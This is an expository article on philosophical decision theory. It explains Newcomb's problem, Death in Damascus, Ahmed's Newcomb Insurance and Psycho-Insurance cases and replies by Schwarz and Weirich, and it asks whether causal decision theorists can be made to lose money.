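# Arguments that causal decision theorists can be made to lose money

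## The two decision rules and what counts as exploiting one of them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what will follow from her choice. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about which probabilities to use. In causal decision theory (CDT), the probabilities reflect only what the act would cause, while in evidential decision theory (EDT) they also reflect what the act would be evidence of.

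The two rules usually recommend the same choice. Studying for an exam, for example, is a sign that one will pass, and it also helps one to pass. The rules disagree when a sign of something good does nothing to produce it. The easiest way to build such a case is to include a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice with a stated accuracy and sets the payoffs based on the forecast. Since 2014, critics of CDT, first the philosopher Arif Ahmed and later Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, have used predictors to describe agents who lose money by following the causal rule.

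### Newcomb's problem

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) published the case that first divided the two rules, a puzzle he got from the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and that he is very rarely wrong.

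| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Write *u*(A, S) for the value of doing act A when the world is in state S. The two rules then rank acts by these two sums, each taken over all the states:

Causal expected utility of A = Σ P(S) × *u*(A, S)

Evidential expected utility of A = Σ P(S | A) × *u*(A, S)

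The two rules differ only in the first factor. P(S) is the agent's unconditional probability for the state, and P(S | A) is her probability for it given that she does A. The causal sum in this simple form works only if her act cannot influence the states. The states can therefore be what the predictor might have forecast last night, but not whether he was right, because that depends partly on what she does now.

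Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, wrote the causal rule differently, using the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would hold". In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act cannot change a forecast that the predictor has already made, so this probability is P(S) and the answer is the same. The causalist also doesn't have to believe that causation is a basic ingredient of the universe, a belief Ahmed attributes to her and regards as superstition. Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, points out that she can state her view entirely in terms of what would be the case if she chose one way or the other.

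Now suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever way people choose, and count a dollar as one unit of value. The evidential sums, which Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) also works through, are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the evidentialist takes one box, which by her calculation has a much higher expected value than taking both. With these payoffs, she would do the same with a less accurate predictor, as long as its accuracy was above 0.5005.

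For the causalist, let *p* be the probability that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000. The second figure is always $1,000 higher. The predictor's accuracy enters only through *p*, because an agent who has some idea of what she will do also has some idea of what he foresaw:

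| Her confidence that she will take one box | Probability *p* that the million is there | Causal value of one box | Causal value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

She may be gloomy or cheerful about the million, but she takes both boxes anyway.

The same conclusion follows without any probabilities. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. An act (or a plan) is dominated when some alternative does better in every state that the agent cannot influence, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. This dominance argument is the main reason people give for taking both boxes.

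Dominance reasoning needs the condition that the act does not influence the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying would make it more likely. Causalists conclude that dominance reasoning is sound whenever the act has no effect on the states. According to Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed allows the argument only where the act is not even evidence about the states, and in Newcomb's problem it is very strong evidence. The dominance argument therefore does little to settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists, since each side has its own version of the principle.

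### When an agent counts as exploited

The two-boxer usually goes home with $1,000 and the one-boxer with a million. Evidentialists ask why the two-boxer isn't rich if her choice is rational, and causalists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Whichever side is right, nobody has exploited the two-boxer, because she gains at least $1,000 and never hands over money she could have kept.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that a causalist facing Newcomb's problem can work out that the opaque box will be empty, and so would not pay more than $1,000 to play. That limit assumes a predictor who almost never errs. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a two-boxer who foresees her own choice can expect $11,000 and might reasonably pay up to that amount. But the organizer also pays out $11,000 on average each time a two-boxer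 plays, so he cannot expect to profit from her at any price she would accept.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for something worse than a poor result, namely a voluntary loss of money. They say an agent loses money voluntarily when she could have walked away losing nothing. To exploit a decision rule is to set up a situation in which an agent loses money voluntarily because she follows the rule. They give two reasons for using this standard. First, every rule does badly in some decision problem, since a rich eccentric could pay people for following a different rule, and it would be silly to demand that a rule do best under every such eccentric. Second, someone who thinks one-boxing is right might still dismiss Newcomb's problem on the grounds that nobody will ever face it, but if an agent can be made to hand over money, other people have an incentive to put her in that situation.

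The charges that critics bring against CDT are not all of this kind, and they differ in strength.

Suppose an agent buys a ticket for $10, and tickets bought by people like her pay out $8 on average. She has made an expected loss, meaning a loss on average according to the probabilities given what she actually does, though she may still win this time. But before buying, she may have valued the same ticket at $12 using her unconditional probabilities, which are the ones her causalist rule uses. A critic who calls the purchase a loss is weighting the payouts by their probabilities given the purchase, as an evidentialist does. A causalist can dispute that weighting, but the critic isn't quite begging the question, because if the $8 average is accurate, an agent who keeps buying these tickets will grow poorer.

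In a sure loss, the agent loses in every possible state, whatever the probabilities, although an available alternative would have lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this charge more convincing than one based on expected loss. Causalists and evidentialists disagree about what "expectation" should mean, so an argument that doesn't use expectations is harder to dismiss.

It is difficult for a critic to show that CDT leads to such a loss. If walking away costs nothing and some act loses money in every state, then walking away dominates that act. A dominated act always has the lower causal expected utility, so the causalist will never choose it in a single decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the critic can get around this by using a predictor who is never wrong, so that the states in which the causalist would have won do not occur. The other way is to make her choose more than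 once.

A diachronic Dutch book is a series of offers at different times, each accepted by the agent's own rule, that together produce a sure loss. In the simplest version, she buys a ticket on Monday for $10 and sells it back on Tuesday for $9. She loses a dollar however the draw turns out, and she would have lost nothing if she had refused both deals. This avoids the dispute about average losses but raises another. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as common, an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her, and a series of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational. A defender of CDT who takes this view can admit that the agent loses the dollar and deny that any single decision was a mistake. So the Dutch book makes the stronger claim about losing money, but an expected loss in a single choice can't be blamed on the series.

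The last charge, that the agent refuses a valuable hedge, differs from the others. An agent who turns down a $1 policy against an even chance of losing $1,000 gives no one any money. Her fault, if it is one, is that she forgoes protection worth about $500 to save a dollar. A critic has to show that the hedge is worth that much, which brings back the question of which probabilities to use. This is the weakest of the charges as a way of extracting money, but the advice to refuse the hedge can look the worst if the hedge protects the agent's life.

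### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a causalist who has decided to take both boxes has no reason to reconsider. The money-losing cases need an agent with a reason to reconsider after deciding. They are modeled on a story that Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory in the same 1978 paper. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night. Death finds him there the next day, because the appointment was always for Aleppo.

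Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. Nothing the man does now can change the entry. Yet whether he goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, his choice is strong evidence that the book lists the city he chose, and therefore that he will die.

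Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, put numbers on a version in which the man values his life at $1,000, the journey to Aleppo costs $1, and Death is never wrong. Suppose he begins 90% confident that he will stay. He is then 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying has a causal expected utility of 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing has one of 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. Fleeing looks far better. But he knows himself to be someone who does what looks better, so he must now raise his confidence that he will flee, and with it his confidence that Death will be waiting in Aleppo. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the worse Aleppo looks. Their payoffs give the following values along the way:

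| His confidence that he will stay | Causal value of staying | Causal value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100 | $899 |
| 0.6 | $400 | $599 |
| 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 0.4 | $600 | $399 |
| 0.1 | $900 | $99 |

He has reason to lean towards fleeing above the middle row and towards staying below it. If he adjusts his confidence gradually, instead of becoming certain each time one city looks better, he ends at 0.5005, where both cities look equally good and he has no reason to shift further. In the original story the journey is free, and he ends at exactly 0.5.

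Deliberation can come to rest in an equilibrium, a state of decision or indecision that still looks best once the agent takes into account that she is in it. In Newcomb's problem, the equilibrium is a decision to take both boxes. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that growing confidence that one will take both boxes gives one no reason to do otherwise, so deliberation may lead directly to near certainty. Causal decision theorists disagree about how much the equilibrium matters. James Joyce holds that an agent should use all the free information her deliberation gives her, which brings her to the equilibrium before she acts. Armendt thinks that CDT applies at every moment during deliberation, and that someone who has to stop early should do whatever looks best when she stops.

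Ratifiability is a related idea that applies to acts. An act is ratifiable if CDT still ranks it best on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the notion to bring EDT closer to causalist verdicts, and Paul Weirich and William Harper later restated it with the causal formula. Two-boxing is ratifiable because, if the agent has chosen both boxes, the million is probably missing, and both boxes are worth $11,000 against $10,000 for one. One-boxing is not ratifiable, because on the supposition that she has chosen it, both boxes would be worth $991,000 against $990,000 for one. In the Damascus case, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable, because on the supposition that the man has chosen either, CDT ranks the other higher.

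The man does have a ratifiable act if he carries a fair coin whose fall Death cannot foresee. If he supposes that he will let the coin decide, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so no option is better than tossing it, provided the journey is free. Harper (2022), in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, compares this with a zero-sum game. Choosing each city with equal probability is the man's only strategy that would give Death no reason to change his own if he learned of it in advance.

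Being evenly undecided is different from tossing a coin, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. A man at equilibrium with no coin still ends up in one city, and a good enough predictor knows which. In Soares and Levinstein's version, each city is then worth $499.50 to him by the causal rule, as though he had about an even chance of living, when in fact he is certain to die. Given what he does, staying is worth nothing and fleeing is worth minus one dollar, so an evidentialist would stay and save the fare. The dollar is a minor loss for a man with a day to live, and in the original story, where travel is free, he loses nothing he could have kept. But the example shows that a causalist can finish deliberating, with every belief up to date, and still value her options far above what she will get from them. Ahmed's challenge, as Harper relates it, starts from there. Someone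 offers the man a fair coin at a price, and under the causal rule he should refuse it, however low the price.

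## Newcomb Insurance: betting on the predictor after choosing boxes (2014)

In 2014, the same year as the case of the coin, Ahmed published *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a book-length defense of EDT. In it he made another argument against the causal rule by adding a second choice to Newcomb's problem, and he called the result Newcomb Insurance.

The agent faces the two boxes again, but with smaller sums and nothing in the clear box. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both. After she chooses, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must also bet on whether he predicted her choice correctly. She is almost certain that he did. A bet on "accurate" wins $25 if he was right and loses $75 if he was wrong. A bet on "inaccurate" wins $75 if he was wrong and loses $25 if he was right.

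A plan settles what she does at both stages, so she has four plans. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, tabulates them like this:

| Plan | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $100 + $25 = $125 | $0 − $75 = −$75 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
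| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $100 + $75 = $175 | $0 − $25 = −$25 |

### Working backwards

A myopic agent makes each choice without considering later ones. An agent who practices sophisticated choice predicts what she will choose later and takes that into account now, so she reasons backward from the last choice. Most people think the sophisticated approach is more reasonable.

When she bets, the agent already knows which boxes she took, so she can infer what the predictor probably expected. If he is right 99 times in 100, a bet on "accurate" is worth 0.99 × $25 − 0.01 × $75 = $24, and a bet on "inaccurate" is worth −$24. Causalists and evidentialists use the same probabilities here, because the bet neither affects whether he was right nor provides evidence about it. Both therefore favor "accurate" as long as he is right more than three times in four.

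At the first stage, then, she knows that she will bet on "accurate". Let *p* be her probability that he predicted one box. The causal values are:

One box: $125 × *p* − $75 × (1 − *p*) = $200 × *p* − $75

Both boxes: $25 × *p* + $25 × (1 − *p*) = $25

Taking one box is better if *p* is above 0.5, and taking both is better if it is below. Leaning towards a choice makes it look better, whereas in Death in Damascus leaning towards a city made that city look worse. An agent who has decided on one box puts *p* at 0.99 and values one box at $123 and both boxes at $25. An agent who has decided on both puts *p* at 0.01 and values one box at −$73 and both boxes still at $25. Both choices are ratifiable, and the one she settles on may depend on where her deliberation began.

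The myopic agent ignores the upcoming bet when she chooses boxes. Because the clear box is empty, taking one box and taking both are each worth $100 × *p* to her, and CDT permits either. (A single cent in the clear box would make her take both.) At the second stage she bets on "accurate", as the other agents do. Looking ahead can change which boxes the agent takes, but not her bet.

Both plans that include this bet are dominated. If she takes one box and bets "accurate", she gets $125 or −$75, when taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" would have brought $175 or −$25. If she takes both boxes and bets "accurate", then in either state she gets $25 instead of the $75 she would have got by taking one box and betting "inaccurate". Whatever the predictor predicted, she ends up with $50 less than she would have had under a plan that she could have identified before she started.

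Ahmed (2018) argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that such cases arise because a causalist who is deciding whether to do something ignores what the act is evidence of, if the evidence concerns things the act cannot affect. Once she has acted, she uses that evidence in her next decision. In Newcomb Insurance, she values both of her options at the first stage using a single *p*, but at the second stage she uses 0.99 or 0.01, depending on what she did. Ahmed blames the idea that an agent has a special perspective on her own prospective acts, from which connections that any observer could see are either invisible or irrelevant.

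### What the case proves

When the predictor is right, this agent gains $125 or $25. She loses money only if she takes one box and he wrongly expected her to take both. This is not exploitation by the standard that Oesterheld and Conitzer later set. Ahmed needed a different two-stage case, Psycho-Insurance, to show a guaranteed loss.

The evidentialist follows a dominated plan too. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the plans have these values:

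| Plan | Causal value before the first choice | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "accurate" | $200 × *p* − $75 | $123 |
| One box, bet "inaccurate" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "accurate" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "inaccurate" | $200 × *p* − $25 | −$23 |

EDT recommends taking one box and betting "accurate", whether the agent chooses the whole plan at once or one step at a time. Taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate" dominates that plan, but an evidentialist doesn't see this as a reason to switch, because her choice of boxes is evidence about the prediction. She can also point out that people who carry out the dominating plan almost always lose $25.

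The causalist can't dismiss the problem so easily, because dominance was her main reason for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed traces that reasoning to a principle that Weirich states this way: an option is irrational if the agent knows that it leaves her worse off, given her situation, than some identifiable alternative would have. Someone who buys a lottery ticket may be sure that another ticket would have been better, but she doesn't know which one, so her choice isn't irrational under this principle. The one-boxer's choice is, however, because she knows that taking both boxes would have brought her another $1,000.

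Ahmed then argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences. On the sequence version, an agent should not make a sequence of choices if she knows in advance that some identifiable alternative sequence would leave her better off. CDT violates this version in Newcomb Insurance. If the causalist must accept both versions or neither, she has to give up the single-choice version, and with it her argument for two-boxing. Ahmed concludes that the single-choice principle is "completely unmotivated".

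So the case challenges a reason for accepting CDT, but it does not show that causalists end up poorer than evidentialists. A causalist who settles on one box does exactly what the evidentialist does and earns the same $125. A causalist who settles on both boxes gets $25 for certain when another plan would have paid $75 for certain, which is more however the states are weighted. Weirich uses this pair of plans to illustrate the objection. Still, to get the $75 she would have had to take one box and then bet against a predictor she considers 99% reliable, and neither rule permits that bet.

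### Only the present act

Schwarz rejects the step from single choices to sequences of choices. He argues that the single-choice principle is attractive because an agent should make the most of the situation she is in. When she picks her boxes, her later bet is part of that situation. She can predict the bet but can't directly choose it yet, so she should treat it as she would another person's act.

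He draws a comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose both betray. The first prisoner would have preferred that neither did, or, better still, that only she did. She could not have brought about either outcome, so neither shows that she chose badly. A rule that forbade any group to act in a way that left its members worse off than some other combination of acts would make each member blameworthy for what the others did.

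Weirich replies to Ahmed in much the same way. Ahmed doubts that causalists have any independent reason to keep the principle for single choices but drop it for sequences. Weirich answers that he had already given one in a 2010 book, namely that an agent controls a sequence only indirectly.

The payoffs help the causalist here. Take an agent who has bet on "accurate" after a correct prediction, keep the contents of the opaque box fixed, and see what she would have got by changing her choices:

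| What she changes | She took one box and the $100 is there | She took both and the opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $125 | $25 |
| Only the boxes | $25 | −$75 |
| Only the bet | $75 | −$25 |
| The boxes and the bet | $175 | $75 |

Changing only one act always makes her worse off. She gains only by changing both, and she can't do that at any one moment. An agent who has taken one box might say, "I should have taken both, because then I could bet on 'inaccurate' now and make $175." Schwarz calls this loose talk, because if she had taken both boxes, she would still be betting on "accurate" now and would get $25.

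The prisoners are an imperfect comparison because each cares about her own sentence, whereas the agent wants as much money as possible at both stages. A closer comparison would be two partners who split their winnings, one picking the boxes and the other placing the bet. If they have reached $125 with the $100 in the box, neither partner can raise the total alone, even though they want the same thing and know the same facts. To get $175, they would have to change their choices together. This comparison makes the control reply more convincing than the prisoners do. It also shows that the motive for the single-choice principle does not carry over to sequences, so Ahmed's "completely unmotivated" is too strong.

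### When nothing changes between the stages

Schwarz doesn't think this resolves the case. Sequences of choices can go wrong for familiar reasons, such as a change in the agent's desires or a lapse of memory, but otherwise one would expect planning and acting to agree. He calls a plan rationally choosable if the agent could rationally choose it in a single decision among all the plans, and rationally implementable if she could rationally take each step when she came to it. If an agent has stable desires, updates her beliefs properly and knows that she will choose rationally, it is natural to think that a plan is choosable if and only if it is implementable.

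Newcomb Insurance appears to be a counterexample, and it is more puzzling because so little changes between the two stages. Suppose she has decided to take both boxes. Taking them doesn't change her desires, and she learns only that it is now time to bet. It seems that she could just as well make both choices at once, and that doing so would just be choosing a plan. But by the causal values in the earlier table, each plan with a bet on "accurate" is worth $50 less than a plan with a bet on "inaccurate", whatever the value of *p*. So under CDT, she should bet against the predictor if she chooses a plan, but on him if she takes the stages in turn.

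Schwarz accepts the difference and explains it by what the causalist controls. If she makes both choices at the same time, she controls both, and the table of four plans describes her decision correctly. If she makes one after the other, the table is wrong because she never controls both at once. This position is consistent but has an odd result. A causalist who marks both answers on one form should bet against the predictor. If she hands in the first answer and gets the second form a minute later, she should bet on him, even if she learns nothing unexpected in that minute.

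In the simultaneous version, she also can't settle on a plan. If she leans towards taking both boxes and betting "inaccurate", she becomes confident that the opaque box is empty, so taking one box and betting "inaccurate" looks better. If she leans towards that plan instead, she becomes confident that the $100 is there, so taking both looks better again. The only equilibrium is perfect indecision between these two plans, as in Death in Damascus. Schwarz first assumes that the predictor can foresee her indecision but not which act she will end up choosing. His forecast is then a guess, and each plan is worth $75 to her.

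The same assumption gives her a third possible equilibrium when the stages come in turn. She can remain undecided about the boxes, end up taking one or both, and then bet on "inaccurate", because a guess is wrong half the time and that bet pays three times what it risks. She averages $75, and her plan is not dominated. A causalist who could show that this was the only reasonable way to handle the problem could answer Ahmed, and Schwarz allows that some theories of how deliberation unfolds might support that claim. He prefers a version of CDT that recommends the best equilibrium, meaning the one that is worth most on the supposition that she is in it. In that equilibrium she decides to take one box and then bets on "accurate", for a total of $125.

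Now suppose the predictor can also foresee what she does when undecided. Being undecided between the two plans that bet on "inaccurate" is then worth only $25, because she expects to lose the bet. Schwarz finds that the simultaneous problem has a different equilibrium, in which she is undecided about the boxes and bets on "accurate" either way, for an average of $75. He thinks this makes the puzzle less striking, since she now makes the same bet in both versions. But it also weakens his explanation, because this agent controls both acts and still carries out a dominated plan, so a lack of control can't be the reason. He would have to rely instead on his distinction between choosing an act and merely performing it, and say that she never chose the plan because she never stopped being undecided.

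### When more control brings less money

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz also lets the agent toss a fair coin at the first stage to decide between one box and both. The predictor can foresee the toss but not how the coin will land. Tossing the coin and then betting on "inaccurate" brings her an average of $125 if the opaque box contains the $100 and $25 if it does not. Of the six plans, this is the only one she can rationally settle on in advance. Because the predictor can only guess what a coin-tosser will take, the opaque box holds the money half the time, and she averages $75.

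If she takes the stages in turn and follows the best-equilibrium rule, she takes one box, bets on "accurate" and gets $125. So she does better without the power to choose a whole plan, and she should refuse any offer to bind her later choice. According to Schwarz, this is because the extra control changes what the predictor foresees. An agent who can choose a plan can't stably intend to take one box, so the predictor is less likely to have put the money there. The coin plan does at least as well as the step-by-step choices if the contents of the box are held fixed. An agent who picks it is like the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, who also makes the most of a box that is probably empty.

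So the dominated plan can be more profitable, even among causalists. A critic who wants to show that breaking the sequential principle costs an agent money needs a different example.

A more permissive version of CDT allows any ratifiable act, whether or not it belongs to the best equilibrium. It lets the agent toss the coin and then bet on "inaccurate", so her one choosable plan is also implementable. Schwarz proves that this holds generally for the permissive rule, under some technical assumptions and except in cases he calls bizarre. But the permissive rule also lets her take both boxes and bet on "accurate" for $25, so it doesn't satisfy Ahmed's principle for sequences either.

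The best-equilibrium rule can even require an agent to abandon a plan halfway through. In Schwarz's Two Buttons case, she decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another, and an infallible predictor has set the payoffs according to what he foresaw. If he foresaw that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If he foresaw anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only plan she can settle on in advance is to press both, for $10. Pressing only the first would pay $12, but if she intended that, she would see that pressing neither paid $15. Once she has pressed the first button, she can no longer press neither, so she can settle on leaving the second alone. The rule then requires her to do so, because $12 is more than $10.

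Causalists may not be the only ones who change course in this way. Gerard Rothfus argues in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) that any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge of inconsistency over time, given the assumptions about belief behind the charge against causalists. If he is right, the inconsistency does not by itself favor EDT.

In Newcomb Insurance and Two Buttons, an agent who chooses step by step still profits when the predictor is right. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow raised a less favourable case in the comments on Schwarz's post. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, for free. She may then keep it or pay $60 to exchange it for the next in order, with A following C. A predictor whom she trusts completely has predicted which box she will end up with. He has left that box empty, put $100 in the next one and a bill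 for $100 in the remaining one.

Say she has picked A, and let *x* be her probability that she will keep it. If he foresaw that she would keep it, A is empty and B holds $100. If he foresaw the exchange, B is empty and A holds the bill. The causal values are:

Keep A: −$100 × (1 − *x*) = $100 × *x* − $100

Pay for B: $100 × *x* − $60

Paying is always $40 better, so CDT recommends that she pay, as it would if she had picked B or C. She ends up with an empty box and $60 less than she started with, though she could have picked the same box at the beginning and kept it for free.

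Schwarz replies that if the predictor can't foresee how she will resolve her indecision about the first pick, all three forecasts are equally likely, and she should keep whatever she has. If the predictor can foresee it, Schwarz agrees that she has to pay. The control reply still applies, since at the second stage she can no longer pick the other box for free. But Schwarz admits that the case is worrying, and it is worse for the causalist than Newcomb Insurance, because here she pays because she follows her rule at each step.

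## Psycho-Insurance: a hedge that guarantees a loss (2014)

Psycho-Insurance, from the last chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, is Ahmed's own example of a case in which a causalist is certain to lose money. It adds a bet to a simpler case about a button, which Andy Egan had already used against CDT.

### The Psychopath Button

The button comes from a 2005 draft of Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, which the *Philosophical Review* published in 2007. Paul can press it to kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would far rather live alongside them than die. He is fairly sure that he is not a psychopath, but he is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

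In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz gives pressing a value of 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and doing nothing a value of 0. If Paul's probability that he is a psychopath is *r*, pressing has a causal expected utility of 10 × (1 − *r*) − 90 × *r*, or 10 − 100 × *r*, which is positive when *r* is below 0.1. Pressing would not turn Paul into a psychopath, so CDT uses the probability he has before he acts. If that is 0.05, pressing has an expected utility of 5, and according to CDT he should press. But conditional on pressing, his probability that he is a psychopath might be 0.95, which would give pressing an expected utility of −85.

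Egan thinks it is irrational for Paul to press the button. He holds that someone with two options should not normally choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. He found that nearly everyone shared his intuition about the button, but that some people did not share it about a similar case he offered, in which a would-be murderer has bad aim. Egan had been a causalist himself, and he admitted that he had no other theory to offer.

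Causalists can reply that Paul will lose his confidence as he deliberates. If pressing were the rational choice, and he knew that he was rational, he would know that he was going to press and could no longer be confident that he was not a psychopath. As in Death in Damascus, the more he leans towards either option, the better the other one looks. According to Schwarz, the only equilibrium is for Paul to be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press. He is then 90% confident that he is not a psychopath, and both options are worth zero. Weirich describes another reply, in which pressing still has the higher causal expected utility, but a separate principle of choice allows Paul to refrain because pressing would be worth so little on the supposition that he pressed.

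In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), Ahmed argued that if the familiar Newcomb cases do not refute CDT, Egan's cases do not either. But in his 2014 book he tried to show that a causalist can't avoid Egan's objection by leaving Paul undecided. His argument compares Egan's button, A, with a second button, B. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but it charges a small fee, and pressing it is no sign of psychopathy. Everyone agrees that pressing B is better than doing nothing. In a choice between A and B, a causalist must prefer A, because the two buttons do the same thing and A is free. Ahmed concludes that she must also prefer A to doing nothing, which is the preference Egan criticized.

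Schwarz replies that pressing A has a different value in each choice. An agent who must press A or B knows that she will press A, so she becomes confident that she is a psychopath and values A at −90. If her alternative to A is doing nothing, she is mostly inclined to do nothing, and she values A at 0. (He also wonders why choosing A over B would be a sign of psychopathy, since the psychopaths die either way, and suggests that the case needs a strong correlation between being a psychopath and following CDT.) Weirich likewise thinks that a causalist can accept preferences that don't form a consistent chain if the grounds for them change with the options. This reply seems right, because an agent's beliefs about what she will do should depend on her other options.

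### Adding a bet

In Psycho-Insurance, an agent chooses whether to press a button, highly confident from the start that a predictor has correctly predicted her choice. Pressing costs her $1 if he predicted that she would press and pays her $1 if he predicted that she wouldn't. If she doesn't press, she neither gains nor loses money. After choosing, but before learning what he predicted, she may bet that he was right. The bet pays her $0.50 if he was right and costs her $1.50 if he was wrong.

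Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, sets out the four plans as follows:

| Plan | He predicted pressing | He predicted not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, bet | −$1 + $0.50 = −$0.50 | $1 − $1.50 = −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

For someone who has pressed the button, the bet is a hedge, because it makes her money when the button has lost her money, and vice versa. But its terms are so poor that she loses fifty cents overall either way. She would have lost nothing if she had neither pressed the button nor taken the bet.

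To see how CDT can lead her to that loss, start with the bet. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, the bet is worth $0.50 × *a* − $1.50 × (1 − *a*), which is positive when *a* is above 0.75. At 99% it is worth $0.48. Causalists and evidentialists both take it, just as they both bet on the predictor in Newcomb Insurance. A sophisticated agent therefore knows at the first stage that she will bet later. Let *q* be her probability that he expected her to press. The causal values are:

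Press: −$0.50 × *q* − $0.50 × (1 − *q*) = −$0.50

Don't press: −$1.50 × *q* + $0.50 × (1 − *q*) = $0.50 − $2 × *q*

Pressing is better when $0.50 − $2 × *q* is below −$0.50, that is, when *q* is above 0.5. An agent who puts *q* at 0.7 values not pressing at −$0.90 and pressing at −$0.50, so she presses, takes the bet, and loses $0.50 whatever he predicted. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book against CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer published theirs seven years later.

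A myopic agent, who ignores the coming bet, can lose the fifty cents too. The button alone is worth $1 × (1 − *q*) − $1 × *q*, so she would press it when *q* was *below* 0.5 and then take the bet.

An evidentialist doesn't press. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she values not pressing and then betting at $0.48, compared with −$0.50 for pressing and then betting. Her plan makes money on average, although it is dominated by pressing and refusing the bet, which would pay $0.50 more in either state.

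Weirich describes the objection differently. In his account, the causalist foresees her bet and does not press, and her fault is following this same dominated plan. A causalist behaves this way when *q* is below 0.5. The reply from Newcomb Insurance, that an agent controls only her present choice, also applies to her. Only a causalist who presses and then bets is certain to lose money.

### Where her deliberation ends

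Schwarz points out that Ahmed does not specify whether *q* is supposed to be above 0.5 when the agent starts deliberating or when she finishes. This matters because *q* changes with what she expects to do, as *p* did in Newcomb's problem, so an agent who starts at 0.7 can't simply stay there.

Schwarz finds three apparent equilibria. He assumes that the predictor can foresee what she will do even if she never makes up her mind, and for simplicity the figures below treat him as always right:

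| Her state | What she expects to get | What she would expect from choosing otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to press | −$0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Decided not to press | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Evenly undecided | $0 | −$0.50 from either choice |

When she is evenly undecided, *q* is 0.5 and each option has a causal value of −$0.50. But the predictor foresees what she will end up doing, so she will lose fifty cents if she presses and gain fifty cents if she doesn't, for an average of zero. She therefore values her options below what she will get from them on average, whereas the undecided man in Damascus valued his far above what he would get.

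The version of CDT determines which of these states it allows. Permissive CDT accepts all ratifiable acts, while best-equilibrium CDT accepts only the best of them.

Under best-equilibrium CDT, she should decide not to press wherever she started, even at 0.7. Once she does, *q* will fall almost to zero, and she takes the bet and wins fifty cents, as the evidentialist does. Permissive CDT allows this too, but it apparently also allows her to settle on pressing, which leads to the sure loss. Schwarz counts this as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium version.

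That version is a concession to the evidentialist, however. It uses the causal formula to decide which acts are ratifiable, but then ranks those acts by their evidential expected utility, which is what each is worth on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. The rule still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because taking one box is never ratifiable there. But when two acts are ratifiable, a causalist who follows the rule chooses the one that would be better news, which she refused to count as a reason in Newcomb's problem.

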